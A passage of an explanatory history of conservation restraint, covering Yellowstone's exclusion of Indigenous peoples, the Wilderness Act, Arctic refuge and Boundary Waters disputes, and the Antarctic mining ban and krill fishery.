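People had been using the Yellowstone region for more than ten thousand years. In the nineteenth century the Tukudika, a Shoshone people whom settlers called the Sheep Eaters, lived in its mountains. Bannock, Crow, Blackfeet, Nez Perce and other Shoshone groups came to hunt, gather plants and collect obsidian for tools. A strip along the park's northern edge was part of the Crow reservation under an 1868 treaty until the Crow gave it up in 1882.

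Congress didn't mention any of these peoples in the 1872 Act. The committee had discussed farmers, miners and tourists at some length, and wrote as if nobody had a prior claim to the land.

Park officials began trying to keep Indigenous people out after 1877, when several hundred Nez Perce crossed Yellowstone while fleeing the army. Some of their warriors captured tourists and killed two. Fighting with the Bannock followed the next year, and Philetus Norris, the superintendent, feared that visitors would stay away. By about 1880 most of the Tukudika had moved to reservations, and Norris travelled to the Crow, Shoshone and Bannock agencies to seek promises from their leaders that their people would stay out of the park. He also spread the story that Indigenous people had always avoided the area because they were afraid of the geysers. The story served the park's interests but was mostly false,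 since archaeologists have found camps near the hot springs.

In the Fort Bridger treaty of 1868, the United States promised the Shoshone and Bannock that they could hunt on its unoccupied lands for as long as there was game and peace with the settlers nearby. Much of the best hunting was outside the park, in the forests south of Yellowstone. Settlers around Jackson Hole earned money by guiding wealthy sportsmen, and the park's army commanders complained that Indigenous hunters were killing elk that had wandered out of the park. In July 1895 a posse of settlers arrested a group of Bannock families and shot at them when they tried to escape, killing an old man.

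That year a Bannock man named Race Horse became the defendant in a test case. He had killed seven elk in Wyoming, in breach of the state's game law, but claimed a treaty right to hunt. A lower federal court released him, and the Supreme Court reversed that decision in *Ward v. Race Horse* (1896). It held that the treaty right had ended when Wyoming became a state in 1890, because a new state had to have the same power over its game as the older states. Justice Henry Brown dissented, arguing that Congress had not said it was cancelling the treaty when it admitted Wyoming.

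The Court did not overrule this reasoning until 2019, after four generations had grown up without the hunting the treaty had promised. In *Herrera v. Wyoming*, which concerned a Crow hunter and a similar treaty, it held by five votes to four that statehood had not ended the right to hunt.

Other parks excluded people in similar ways. In 1895 the Blackfeet sold the government a strip of mountains in Montana but kept the right to hunt and cut wood there for as long as it remained public land. When Congress made the area part of Glacier National Park in 1910, officials treated those rights as having ended. The land was still public, so the Blackfeet reasonably felt cheated.

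The American government protected animals and scenery from its own citizens, and it put part of the burden on Native peoples who were too weak to refuse. In Yellowstone, the soldiers who kept commercial poachers away from the bison also kept out families whose people had hunted there for centuries. Brazil and India at least closed land for the benefit of the people living on it.

### Wolves and bison

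Yellowstone's staff also decided which animals deserved protection. Visitors liked elk, and ranchers nearby hated wolves, so government hunters and rangers killed at least 136 wolves in the park between 1914 and 1926. By the end of the 1920s the park had no wolf packs. Without wolves or hunting, the elk multiplied and ate the young willows and aspens. Rangers then shot elk, or trapped them and shipped them elsewhere, until the late 1960s.

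Ecologists gradually persuaded the Park Service that predators belonged in Yellowstone. In 1973 Congress passed the Endangered Species Act, which required the government to help wolves recover. In 1995 and 1996 federal biologists released 31 wolves from western Canada in the park, over the objections of ranchers' organisations, which sued. The biologists designated the wolves an experimental population, which let ranchers shoot any that attacked their livestock. About 100 wolves now live in the park in most years. But they can be hunted once they leave it, and in the winter of 2021–22 hunters and trappers killed 25 outside the boundary.

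Tens of millions of bison once lived across the continent, but by 1902 Yellowstone had only about two dozen. The staff brought in others from private owners and for decades raised bison much as ranchers raise cattle. The park now has around 5,000.

In hard winters many of Yellowstone's bison walk down into Montana to find grass, but the state government doesn't want them there. Some carry brucellosis, a disease that makes cows miscarry and that bison probably first caught from cattle. Under an agreement with the state, the Park Service captures bison near the boundary and sends some to slaughter, while hunters shoot others just outside. Together they removed about 1,500 in the winter of 2022–23. Ranchers have reason to worry, because a ranch could lose its herd in an outbreak, but investigators have traced the recent cattle infections around Yellowstone to elk, which roam much more freely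 than bison.

Many of the hunters at the boundary now come from tribes with treaty rights, and the Park Service has sent several hundred healthy bison to tribal herds. This returns part of what the tribes lost, though they still can't hunt inside the park.

Yellowstone's wild animals are better off than they would have been on ranchland. But a bison's safety depends on whether it is inside the park boundary, and wolves were absent for about seventy years, until public attitudes changed and they were reintroduced.

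### The Wilderness Act of 1964

By the middle of the twentieth century, many people who loved the parks thought roads, hotels and campgrounds were ruining them. The Forest Service had set aside roadless areas in the national forests, but it could shrink them whenever it wanted the timber. Howard Zahniser, who ran a campaign group called the Wilderness Society, wanted a law that neither the Forest Service nor the National Park Service could undo. He spent eight years drafting and redrafting the bill, and died four months before President Lyndon Johnson signed it.

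The Wilderness Act defines wilderness as a place "untrammeled by man, where man himself is a visitor who does not remain". Zahniser chose "untrammeled", which means unrestrained, and resisted suggestions to use "undisturbed". An area could therefore qualify even if people had once logged it, as long as they now let it develop on its own.

The Act bans permanent roads and commercial enterprises in wilderness areas, apart from services such as guiding. It also bans temporary roads, motor vehicles, motorboats, aircraft landings, structures and mechanical transport, which officials interpret as including bicycles. Managers can make exceptions for emergencies and for the minimum work needed to run the area.

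Western members of Congress obtained larger exceptions. Ranchers could keep grazing livestock wherever they already did. Prospectors could stake new mining claims in national forest wilderness until the end of 1983, and anyone with a valid claim by then could work it afterwards. The president can also approve reservoirs and power lines in national forest wilderness. The bill's sponsors had to accept these concessions to get it passed, but they did less damage than Zahniser's allies feared, partly because few prospectors found deposits worth developing in such remote places.

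Wayne Aspinall, the Colorado congressman who chaired the House committee responsible for the bill, also insisted that Congress pass a law for each addition to the wilderness system, because he expected this to keep the system small. Earlier drafts would have let the president add areas unless Congress objected. Aspinall's change also means that only Congress can remove a designation, so a president who dislikes a wilderness area can leave it short of staff but can't abolish it by executive order.

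The Interior Department has found at least one way to give up wilderness in Alaska without a vote in Congress. In October 2025 it agreed to trade away a strip of the Izembek wilderness so that a road to an airport can be built, relying on a land-exchange clause in a separate law. The road would help the residents of King Cove reach a hospital.

Aspinall was wrong about the size. The Act immediately protected about 9 million acres, and Congress has since expanded the system to about 112 million acres, an area larger than California. Just over half is in Alaska, where a single law added some 56 million acres in 1980. Much of the rest is high mountains and desert, so the total exaggerates what the country gave up. Congress mostly avoided areas with good timber or known minerals, and when it did protect such an area, it often drew the boundary to leave those resources out.

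### Oil in the Arctic refuge

The Arctic National Wildlife Refuge, in north-east Alaska, includes a coastal plain of about 1.5 million acres where a large caribou herd gives birth. Geologists have long suspected that the plain holds oil. Oil & Gas Journal's *Oil majors opt out of federal ANWR lease sale* (2026) cites a government estimate of 4.25 to 11.8 billion barrels of recoverable oil.

In 1980 the House of Representatives wanted to make the coastal plain of the Arctic refuge a wilderness area, while Alaska's senators wanted to explore it for oil. After Ronald Reagan won the presidency that November, the House accepted the Senate's weaker bill for fear of getting something worse. The law more than doubled the refuge to about 19 million acres and made 8 million of them wilderness. It left the coastal plain out of the wilderness but banned oil production there until Congress decided otherwise.

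That ban lasted 37 years, although Congress nearly ended it several times. In 1995 Congress approved drilling in a budget bill, but President Bill Clinton vetoed it. In 2005 opponents blocked drilling with a Senate filibuster, which lets 41 senators stop most bills. In 2017 Republicans avoided the filibuster by putting drilling in a tax bill, which could pass with a simple majority under the Senate's budget rules. The law required the government to hold two lease sales by the end of 2024.

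The first lease sale took place in January 2021, two weeks before Joe Biden became president. Biden paused the programme by executive order, and in 2023 his Interior Department cancelled the seven leases held by Alaska's state development corporation. A federal judge reversed the cancellations in March 2025. That October, under Donald Trump, the department opened the whole plain to leasing, after Congress passed another law requiring four more sales by 2035, according to Newsmax's *Admin Schedules Arctic Refuge Oil Auction for June 5* (2026).

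The statutes constrained both presidents who favoured drilling and those who opposed it. While the 1980 law stood, presidents who wanted to drill could only ask Congress to change it. After 2017 the law required leasing. Biden could delay it and attach conditions, but his officials still had to hold the second sale in January 2025, which drew no bids. The 8 million acres of wilderness farther south remained closed throughout, because Congress had never voted to open them.

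Oil companies' lack of interest has so far protected the plain better than Biden did. Supporters of the 2017 law expected the first two lease sales to raise almost $1 billion. The sales raised $16.5 million, all from the first, according to a taxpayers' group quoted in Common Dreams' *Climate, Indigenous Groups Rip Trump GOP*. On 5 June 2026 the government offered nearly 690,000 acres, and only two companies bid, one of them the state corporation. They took about 72,000 acres for $3.7 million, and nobody was drilling in the refuge at the time, according to Los Angeles Times' *Limited interest in latest oil and gas lease sale* (2026).

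Oil companies are still interested in northern Alaska. In March 2026, eleven of them made 430 bids in the National Petroleum Reserve, west of the refuge, and the sale raised $164.7 million. Oil & Gas Journal notes that the reserve is close to existing wells and infrastructure. The refuge has neither, and conservation and Indigenous organisations have been suing over its leases since 2020. A future president or Congress could also stop a company before it finished its work there. But the state corporation has approved money for a seismic survey, and a good result could bring the larger companies back.

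Indigenous people disagree about the drilling, so neither environmentalists in Washington nor the oil industry can claim to speak for local people in general. The Gwich'in, who depend on the caribou, consider the calving ground sacred and want permanent protection. Leaders in Kaktovik, the only community inside the refuge, want the jobs and tax revenue and describe drilling as a matter of self-determination.

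### Copper upstream of the Boundary Waters

The Boundary Waters Canoe Area Wilderness is a chain of lakes and forest that runs for about 150 miles along Minnesota's border with Canada. It became part of the wilderness system in 1964, and in 1978 Congress banned mining inside it. Twin Metals, a subsidiary of the Chilean company Antofagasta, wants to mine copper and nickel outside the wilderness but upstream of it. The ore contains sulphur, which can form acid when exposed to air and water, and water from the site flows into the wilderness. Twin Metals says it can avoid the main danger by storing no waste rock above ground.

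The Wilderness Act does not protect the land around a wilderness, so the government had to use a weaker form of protection there. In 2023 Biden's interior secretary, Deb Haaland, signed a public land order closing 225,504 acres of the watershed to new mineral leasing for 20 years, the longest a secretary can close an area that large.

Haaland's land order lasted three years. The Congressional Review Act of 1996 lets Congress overturn a recent agency rule by a simple majority, with no filibuster. The time limit for doing so starts when the agency sends the rule to Congress. Haaland's department had not treated the order as a rule. Trump's officials sent it to Congress almost three years later, apparently to start the time limit, a move that Outdoor Life's *It's a Dark Day for the Boundary Waters* calls legally questionable. The House voted to overturn the order by 214 to 208 in January 2026,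 and the Senate by 50 to 49 in April. Trump signed the resolution that month.

Lundquist reports in *Reversal of mining ban in Boundary Waters could impact Montana* that Congress had never before used the Review Act against a public land order. Senator Tina Smith of Minnesota warned that Congress could now cancel decades-old land orders. The Review Act also prevents an agency from reissuing a rule in substantially the same form unless Congress passes a new law, so the next president may not be able to simply restore the ban.

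In August 2026 Minnesota's governor, Tim Walz, suspended state reviews and permits for copper and nickel mining in the watershed while a lawsuit over the state's mining rules continued, according to Associated Press' *Minnesota governor signs order to stop any mining efforts in Boundary Waters* (2026). Pete Stauber, the local congressman who had introduced the resolution in the House, accused him of "outright war on Northern Minnesota". Some of Stauber's constituents want the mining jobs, while Walz's office pointed to a recreation economy worth nearly $1 billion, according to FOX 9's *Walz signs executive order restricting mining near Boundary Waters*.

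The state also cancelled one of Twin Metals' leases, effective 10 November. The company complained that the site was on land meant to raise money for Minnesota's schools, and said it still held other mineral rights (FOX 9's *Minnesota DNR cancels Twin Metals mineral lease*). Walz's order is even more temporary than Haaland's, because he did not run for re-election and under state law the order expires by April 2027 unless his successor adopts it (La Nación's *Minnesota governor signs order to slow down any mining efforts*).

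On 3 December 2026 Trump signed a law to speed up permits for energy and infrastructure projects. Supporters from both parties argued that delays were holding up clean energy as well as fossil fuels. One provision stops future administrations from revoking permits that earlier ones granted, according to CBS News' *Trump signs sweeping bipartisan permitting reform bill aimed at boosting energy projects*. *Passage of permitting bill threatens the Boundary Waters*, by the campaign group Save the Boundary Waters, says this could lock in new federal leases for Twin Metals. The group has an interest in raising the alarm, and the courts have not yet interpreted the provision. If the group is right, the next president would find it harder to cancel a mining lease near the Boundary Waters than Trump found it to cancel the mining ban.

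Twin Metals still has no mine. It needs state permits as well as federal leases, and the campaigners want Minnesota's legislature to pass a permanent ban in 2027 on this kind of mining in the watershed. Because the ban would be a state law, a new governor could not let it lapse. Congress's ban on mining inside the canoe area remains in force, but it would do little to protect the area if acid came down the river.

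### The roadless rule

An agency rule can last much longer than Haaland's order did. In January 2001, in Clinton's last days as president, the Forest Service banned most road building and logging on 58.5 million acres of national forest. George W. Bush's administration replaced the rule in 2005, but courts reinstated it. Idaho and Colorado later adopted their own versions, which left about 45 million acres under the national rule.

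In August 2026 the agriculture secretary, Brooke Rollins, proposed to repeal the Roadless Rule completely, arguing that it had let forests become overgrown and prone to fire. But the rule already allows thinning and controlled burning to reduce fire risk (Scott, 2026, *USDA Moves to Repeal 'Failed' Roadless Rule*). Jefferson Public Radio's *Trump administration advances plan to rescind protections* (2026) cites research which found that most wildfires in western national forests between 1984 and 2018 started near roads. Roads also help fire crews get in, so this finding isn't conclusive, but the fire-risk argument for repeal looks fairly weak.

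Forest Service officials held 600 public meetings before adopting the rule, while Rollins's department held none before proposing to repeal it. This makes the repeal easier to criticise, but not necessarily illegal. An agency can repeal its own rule if it publishes a proposal, considers public comments and gives adequate reasons, which a court can review. Supporters of the rule in Congress have introduced a bill to make it a statute, which would take the decision away from the department, but the bill lacks the votes to pass.

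The rule may have lasted so long partly because it was cheap. Steve Ellis of Taxpayers for Common Sense, a spending watchdog, said in KERA News' *Trump administration moves to open untouched national forests to logging* (2026) that the government used to build roads for timber sales that lost money. Where that was true, leaving the trees standing saved taxpayers money, and the loss fell on logging companies that had relied partly on a subsidy.

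### The trouble with wilderness

William Cronon's 1995 essay "The Trouble with Wilderness" annoyed many environmentalists, partly because Cronon, a historian, was also an environmentalist. He argued that people's idea of wilderness has changed over time. Europeans had once thought of wild places as frightening wastes. Romantic writers taught them to see God in mountains, and Americans also came to value wild land out of nostalgia for the frontier, which was then closing. Wealthy city people went looking for untouched land, and the government removed the people who lived there to provide it.

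Cronon thought the idea also did harm in the present. If nature is real only where humans are absent, "the place where we are is the place where nature is not". People who believe this may put all their effort into saving distant mountains and neglect the farms, suburbs and polluted neighbourhoods where they could learn to live more responsibly. Cronon sat on the governing council of the Wilderness Society and did not want to abolish wilderness areas, but he wanted people to see the tree in a garden as wild too.

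Donald Waller, a botanist at Cronon's own university, replied that forests and wolves exist regardless of what the Romantics thought about them. Many species, including grizzly bears, need large areas without roads, which gardens can't replace. Fires and floods also need large areas to run their course, and scientists need unmanaged places for comparison with managed ones. The historian Samuel Hays objected that Cronon had described an idea in books and largely ignored the people who campaigned for actual wilderness areas. In Hays's view, most of them were trying to keep a particular valley from being logged and had no theory about humanity's place outside nature.

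Waller is right that the biological case for large wild areas doesn't depend on feelings about the sublime. But that case doesn't answer Cronon's point about Yellowstone, because protecting the wildlife didn't require the government to expel the Tukudika, who had lived among the same elk and bighorn sheep for centuries. The Wilderness Act describes man in the wilderness as a visitor "who does not remain", which fits poorly with most of the people who have ever lived in these places.

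Congress seems to have learned part of this lesson by 1980. When it protected over 100 million acres of Alaska, it let rural residents keep hunting and fishing for food on most of that land, including in wilderness areas and several national parks, and use snowmobiles and motorboats to do so.

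## Antarctica and the ban on mining

Nobody has ever opened a commercial mine in Antarctica, although the continent is larger than the United States and has no government or rangers. The states that run bases there have agreed not to mine it, and no police force would stop one that tried. Yellowstone, by contrast, needed cavalry to protect its last bison from poachers. Many of the same states fish in Antarctic waters or send tourists in growing numbers, so their restraint does not extend to every use of the region.

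### Seals and whales

The first people to exploit the far south showed no restraint. Sealers reached South Georgia, an island north of the present treaty area, in the late eighteenth century. James Weddell, a British sealing captain, estimated that they had taken at least 1.2 million fur seal skins there by the 1820s. After another British captain sighted the South Shetland Islands in 1819, sealers took about 320,000 skins there in two years, again by Weddell's estimate. Soon hardly any seals remained. A few colonies had recovered by the 1870s, and sealers killed those too. Governments agreed on a convention to protect Antarctic seals in 1972, when nobody was hunting them commercially.

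Whaling was a much larger business. The first shore station opened on South Georgia in 1904, and from the 1920s factory ships processed whales on the open sea, where they needed no licence from any government. Whalers killed about two million whales in the Southern Hemisphere during the twentieth century. Biologists estimate that the number of Antarctic blue whales fell from about 239,000 to a few hundred by the early 1970s.

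Governments had founded the International Whaling Commission in 1946 to manage whaling, but for years its quotas were far too high. It protected the blue whales of the Southern Ocean only in the mid-1960s, when there were too few to be worth hunting, and Soviet fleets secretly kept killing them. In 1982 the commission voted to suspend all commercial whaling. This was a sacrifice for Japan and the Soviet Union, which were still hunting the smaller and more numerous minke whales, but Britain and Norway had given up Antarctic whaling in the 1960s because it was no longer profitable.

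Mining is different, because governments banned it before anyone had dug a mine.

### The treaty of 1959

Seven countries claimed parts of Antarctica in the first half of the twentieth century, and the British, Argentine and Chilean claims overlap. In 1952 Argentine sailors fired a machine gun over the heads of a British party trying to land at Hope Bay. The United States and the Soviet Union recognised none of these claims but reserved the right to make their own.

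Twelve governments, including both superpowers, signed the Antarctic Treaty in Washington on 1 December 1959. It covers everything south of 60 degrees south, guarantees freedom of research, and bans military bases, nuclear explosions and the dumping of radioactive waste. Article IV lets states keep their existing territorial claims without requiring other states to recognise them. While the treaty is in force, no state can make a new claim or strengthen an existing one through its activities in Antarctica. Governments therefore have less reason to race for land, since building a research base gives them no legal title to it.

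The treaty also lets voting states inspect one another. Their observers can enter any station at any time, and can inspect ships and aircraft that are loading or unloading in Antarctica. But no administrative body oversees the treaty's implementation, according to NTI's *Antarctic Treaty*. Today 29 states have votes, and another 29 have joined without one. A newcomer earns a vote by doing substantial research in Antarctica. All the voting states must agree on decisions.

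### The mining convention that nobody ratified

The countries that signed the Antarctic Treaty in 1959 left minerals out of it. After the oil shocks of the 1970s, they began to worry that somebody would find a deposit and restart the argument over ownership, so in 1982 they began negotiating rules for mining. They adopted the Convention on the Regulation of Antarctic Mineral Resource Activities in Wellington in 1988.

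The convention would have allowed mining under strict conditions. Companies with a government sponsor could have looked for minerals without prior approval, but a new international commission would have had to agree by consensus before anyone could explore an area in detail or mine it.

The convention could not take effect unless every state with a territorial claim joined it, and in 1989 Australia and France refused. Environmental groups had campaigned for years for a "World Park Antarctica", and two accidents early in 1989 helped them. An Argentine supply ship spilled fuel off the Antarctic Peninsula, and the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska. The Strategist's *The Madrid Protocol at 25* reports that Australia's prime minister, Bob Hawke, went against his officials' advice. He was under pressure at home and abroad, including from the opposition leader, John Howard.

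Australia and France then persuaded the other states to negotiate a ban. The result was the Madrid Protocol, formally the *Protocol on Environmental Protection to the Antarctic Treaty*, which governments signed in 1991, a little over three years after adopting rules for mining. It took effect on 14 January 1998, once all 26 states that had votes in 1991 had ratified it.

### What can happen in 2048

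The ban is a single sentence in Article 7 of the Protocol: "Any activity relating to mineral resources, other than scientific research, shall be prohibited." It covers prospecting as well as mining. The Protocol also makes the continent a natural reserve and requires governments to assess the environmental effects of their activities there.

The mining ban has no expiry date. Many people believe it expires in 2048, a mistake that the Australian Antarctic Program's *The Madrid Protocol* traces to the Protocol's provisions for review. The voting states can change the Protocol at any time if they all agree. From January 2048, there will be a second way to change it.

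1. Any one of the voting states may ask for a review conference. If none asks, there will be no conference.
2. The conference can adopt an amendment by a majority of the Protocol's parties, as long as the majority includes three-quarters of the 26 states that had votes in 1991, which means at least 20 of them.
3. The amendment takes effect only when three-quarters of the current voting states have ratified it, including every one of the 26.
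4. An amendment to the mining ban must also contain a binding set of rules for deciding whether any mining is acceptable, and on what conditions. These rules must protect the interests of claimants and non-claimants alike.

Australia or France could therefore still block mining on its own in 2060. The weak point is an exit clause that the United States wanted before it would sign. If a conference adopts an amendment that has not taken effect within three years, any party may give notice and leave the Protocol two years later. A state that hoped to mine would need at least 20 of the 26 to vote for the change, and would then wait at least five years.

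In *Introducing the Protocol*, the campaign coalition ASOC says any change in 2048 is very unlikely. This seems right as long as most governments oppose mining. But if a large majority came to favour it, one country's veto would only delay them, because the others could withdraw. According to Daily Maverick's *45th Antarctic Treaty Consultative Meeting*, the treaty states signed a non-binding declaration in Helsinki in 2023 that reaffirmed the ban and warned against the 2048 myth.

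### Why nobody mines there

The simplest explanation for the absence of mining in Antarctica is cost. Ice about two kilometres thick on average covers some 98 per cent of the continent, and icebergs would threaten any offshore rig. Companies can get oil, coal and iron much more cheaply elsewhere, so the ban has probably stopped very little mining so far. This fits the wider pattern that protected land tends to be of low value. But governments seem to have thought Antarctic minerals were worth something, since they spent six years writing rules for extracting them and the United States needed an exit clause.

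Rivalry gave them another reason to abstain. A mining company needs a secure licence, and nobody agrees on who can grant one in Antarctica. Britain, Argentina and Chile all claim the Antarctic Peninsula, and each would probably prefer no mine there to a mine licensed by one of the others. Daily Maverick's *The Empire strikes ice* (2025) credits the freeze on claims with helping to prevent war in Antarctica for 66 years. But rivalry can't fully explain the ban, because the rivals had already agreed on the text of the 1988 convention, which offered a peaceful way to share out the mining.

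Public pressure best explains why the governments changed their minds. Hawke could easily refuse the mining convention because no Australian mine had to close and no miner lost a job. The rules also helped the campaigners, who only had to win over one claimant to stop the convention.

Inspections make the ban easier to keep. In January 2026 the United States inspected sites that included Australian, Chinese, Indian and Russian stations, and the treaty states welcomed a report on the inspections, according to the *Host Country Communiqué* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, 2026). A mine would need a port, a power supply and many workers, so nobody could hide it for long. Each government can therefore be fairly confident that its rivals aren't mining while it holds back. But observers can only report what they find, and they have no right to board a foreign survey ship on the open sea.

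Public pressure created the ban, and the cost of mining and rivalry between countries are probably the main reasons it remains in place. Nobody knows whether it would last if a company found a deposit worth mining.

### Russia's seismic surveys

The exemption for scientific research has caused the most serious dispute over the ban. Rosgeo, Russia's state geological company, has surveyed about 4.5 million square kilometres of the Southern Ocean for oil and gas, according to Daily Maverick. Its ship, the Akademik Alexander Karpinsky, maps the rock layers by sending sound waves into the seabed and recording the echoes. Walters (2026), in *Hold my vodka*, reported that Rosgeo claimed in 2020 to have found signs of 70 billion tonnes of oil and gas, or about 500 billion barrels. The figure is a guess from surveys by an agency that gains from interest in its work, and it gives little indication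 of how much oil anyone could profitably extract.

At the treaty meeting in Hiroshima in May 2026, Russia disclosed that the Karpinsky had done seismic work between the Amundsen and Ross seas in the 2024–25 season. Daily Maverick's *Drunk Bond villain, no passport?* (2026) found that the ship's tracking signals had placed it near St Petersburg throughout that season, and concluded that it had probably faked its position. American sanctions, imposed in February 2024, would give the crew a reason to hide. But in February 2023, a year before those sanctions, the ship had also appeared to be heading for Estonia while it was sailing to Antarctica.

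Russia maintains that the surveys are legitimate science. Geologists and oil companies use the same equipment, so scientific surveys differ from commercial ones mainly in their purpose and in whether the results are public. Russia's case is weak on both counts. At a 2019 meeting in St Petersburg, Rosgeo's polar subsidiary said an almost identical survey aimed to assess Antarctica's "mineral resource potential".

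In February 2026 Jim Risch, who chairs the US Senate's foreign relations committee, accused Russia of breaking the treaty, according to allAfrica's *US Senate Chair*. Any party to the Protocol, including the United States, can take a dispute over the mining ban to an arbitral tribunal if a year of talks fails, and the tribunal's decision is binding. No government is known to have brought such a case against Russia.

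Australia brought a similar case against Japan over whaling. Japan had killed thousands of Antarctic minke whales under research permits, and in 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled that Japan's current programme did not qualify as science. Japan returned with a smaller programme the following year. It stopped whaling in the Antarctic only in 2019, when it left the International Whaling Commission and resumed commercial hunting in its own waters. Even if a tribunal ruled against Russia, Russia might change its behaviour just as slowly.

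### Krill and the blocked reserves

Restraint is weaker at sea, where companies already make money from krill, the small, shrimp-like crustaceans that Antarctic whales, seals and penguins eat. The companies turn krill into fish feed, pet food and omega-3 capsules. A separate body, the Commission for the Conservation of Antarctic Marine Living Resources (CCAMLR), manages the fishery, and each of its 27 members has a veto.

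Since 1991 CCAMLR has capped the krill catch in the Atlantic sector at 620,000 tonnes a year. In 2009, when the catch was only 125,826 tonnes, it added a rule that spread the catch over several areas, so that fleets could not take it all from the same feeding grounds. The rule needed regular renewal, which China and Russia blocked in 2024 (Bloom, Press and Goldsworthy, *China and Russia Threaten a Fundamental Principle of the Antarctic Treaty*, 2024). The next season the fleets reached the cap for the first time, and the fishery closed on 1 August 2025, four months early. In 2026 it closed on 12 August, according to ORCA's *Antarctic krill fishery closes early for second year running* (2026).

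The industry's defence is that 620,000 tonnes is less than 1 per cent of the roughly 63 million tonnes of krill in the area (The Fish Site, 2026). This is a good reason to think that krill as a species are not in danger. It is less reassuring for a penguin colony near the Antarctic Peninsula, where the boats concentrate, because the colony can't feed on krill hundreds of kilometres away. The Antarctic fur seal, which had recovered from hunting, is now listed as endangered, with krill availability named as a cause (The Ritz Herald, *ASOC Calls on CCAMLR to Adopt Antarctic Peninsula MPA*, 2026). Warming also affects krill, so it is unclear how much of the seals' decline is due to fishing.

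Norway, like China and Russia, resists limits. It took 63.8 per cent of the krill catch in the decade to 2024, and in 2025 it proposed nearly doubling the cap to 1.2 million tonnes, according to Daily Maverick's *The krill crisis* (2026). The proposal failed. China's share rose to 37 per cent in 2025, when it expanded its fleet from four to five super trawlers (Mongabay's *Antarctic conservation summit closes with stalemate on MPAs, krill fishing rules* (2025)).

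In 2009 CCAMLR also promised a network of marine reserves. It has created two, near the South Orkney Islands in 2009 and in the Ross Sea in 2016. At its October 2026 meeting, China and Russia again blocked a reserve of 456,000 square kilometres that Argentina and Chile had proposed near the Peninsula. The members also failed to agree on new krill rules, although Norway had again asked for a larger catch (UA.News' *CCAMLR fails to agree on marine protected areas and krill rules* (2026)).

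China proposed its own reserve, covering 127,000 square kilometres of the Cosmonauts Sea, off East Antarctica. Daily Maverick's *China’s Antarctic marine protected area has a Soviet name* (2026) reports that the reserve would ban krill fishing in waters where, according to opponents of the fishery, nobody catches krill. It would also expire after 20 years unless every member agreed to renew, amend or replace it.

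When every member has a veto, a rule with an expiry date is much easier to end than one without. A single state that supports the mining ban can keep it in place because the ban has no expiry date. The rule that spread out the krill catch did have one, so any state that disliked it could end it by not agreeing to renew it. Future reserves would have the same weakness if CCAMLR adopted China's model.

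### Tourists and warming

Almost 120,000 people visited Antarctica in 2024–25. Tour operators work largely under voluntary guidelines, and campaigners want binding rules. At talks in Hiroshima, delegates discussed closing some areas, limiting activities and setting quotas, according to The Straits Times' *Antarctic talks fail to better protect emperor penguins* (2026). They also considered charging visitors to fund environmental monitoring (IHO, 2026), but agreed only to keep working on a framework.

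The same meeting considered making the emperor penguin a specially protected species. The International Union for Conservation of Nature had declared it endangered in April 2026, mainly because the sea ice it breeds on now breaks up earlier in the year. Nearly all the voting states supported the proposal, but it failed after China called it premature and Russia sided with China.

Special protection would have restricted ships and tourists, which might have helped the penguins a little, but it could not have kept the sea ice frozen. The Protocol requires states to avoid harming the climate through their activities in Antarctica, but nearly all the emissions that warm the continent come from elsewhere. The delegates agreed to tell the rest of the world that it needed to address these outside pressures. The voting states include the four countries that emit the most carbon dioxide (China, the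 United States, India and Russia), and the treaty does not limit their emissions at home.

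## What kept restraint in place and what wore it down

Enforcement alone clearly doesn't explain why some promises of restraint last. Antarctica has no mines even though it has no police, while illegal mines operate in Brazil's Indigenous territories despite the police there. Comparing the main cases side by side helps show what else matters.

| Case | Sacrifice | Who promised | Who enforced it | Who broke or weakened it | Result so far |
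|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil's isolated peoples | Timber, farmland and minerals in many territories | FUNAI in 1987, then the Constitution | FUNAI, police, courts, Indigenous patrols | Loggers, miners, land grabbers; FUNAI's leaders under Bolsonaro | No general return to seeking contact, but repeated invasions |
| Tanaru land, Brazil | About 8,000 hectares wanted by ranchers | FUNAI | FUNAI | Attackers had killed his people before protection began | Its last inhabitant died in 2022, and ranchers claimed the land |
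| Mashco Piro, Peru | Timber inside the reserve only | Peru's government | Mostly Indigenous neighbours | The state, by licensing logging beside the reserve | Deaths in clashes; expansion unfinished |
| Camisea, Peru | Very little | Peru's government | Ombudsman, against loggers | The state and gas companies | Gas production inside the reserve |
| Block 43, Ecuador | About $1.2 billion a year | Voters in 2023 | Courts without police | The government and Petroecuador | About 40,000 barrels a day |
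| North Sentinel, India | Some fishing and tourism | India's government | Coast guard, navy, police | Fishermen, a missionary, a YouTuber | Still isolated |
| Jarawa reserve, India | Very little | India's government and Supreme Court | Police convoys | The islands' administration | Road still open |
| Great Nicobar, India | Nothing yet | The islands' administration | Courts | India's government | Airport approved, lawsuit under way |
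| Yellowstone | Land that seemed almost worthless | Congress in 1872 | Cavalry, then rangers | Poachers; officials who killed wolves | Wildlife recovered, Native peoples excluded |
| Arctic refuge's coastal plain | Possibly billions of barrels of oil | Congress in 1980 | The 1980 law | Congress in 2017 | Leases sold, no drilling |
| Land upstream of the Boundary Waters | Copper and nickel | Interior secretary in 2023 | Interior Department | Congress and Trump in 2026 | Federal ban gone, no mine yet |
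| Mining in Antarctica | Minerals nobody could yet extract at a profit | Treaty states in 1991 | The same states, through inspections | Nobody has mined; critics accuse Russia of prospecting | No mine |
| Krill near Antarctica | Part of a growing catch | CCAMLR's members | CCAMLR's members | China and Russia in 2024 | Fishery closed early in 2025 and 2026 |

In most of these cases, the state or group of states that made the promise later weakened it. The two promises that have held best, on North Sentinel and in Antarctica, were also among those that required states to give up the least.

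A dozen or so well-known cases are too few to show how often restraint lasts. Protected areas, where law limits the use of land or sea for the sake of nature, provide a much larger sample. Protected Planet's *Discover the world’s protected and conserved areas* lists about 296,000 of them on land. This evidence bears only loosely on isolated peoples, who, unlike forests, can catch influenza from outsiders, but governments have to resist many of the same loggers and miners to protect both.

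### Protected land is often land that few people want

In August 2026 protected areas covered 17.36 per cent of the world's land and 9.81 per cent of its ocean, according to Protected Planet. Environment and Climate Change Canada's *Global trends in conserved areas* (2026) includes other conserved places that governments count, such as watersheds and military land, but leaves out Antarctica because it belongs to no country. On this measure, coverage of land rose from 7.7 per cent in 1990 to 18.4 per cent in June 2026, and coverage of the ocean rose from 0.4 to 10 per cent. Conserving nearly a fifth of the land looks like a big sacrifice, and governments have agreed to aim for 30 per cent by 2030.

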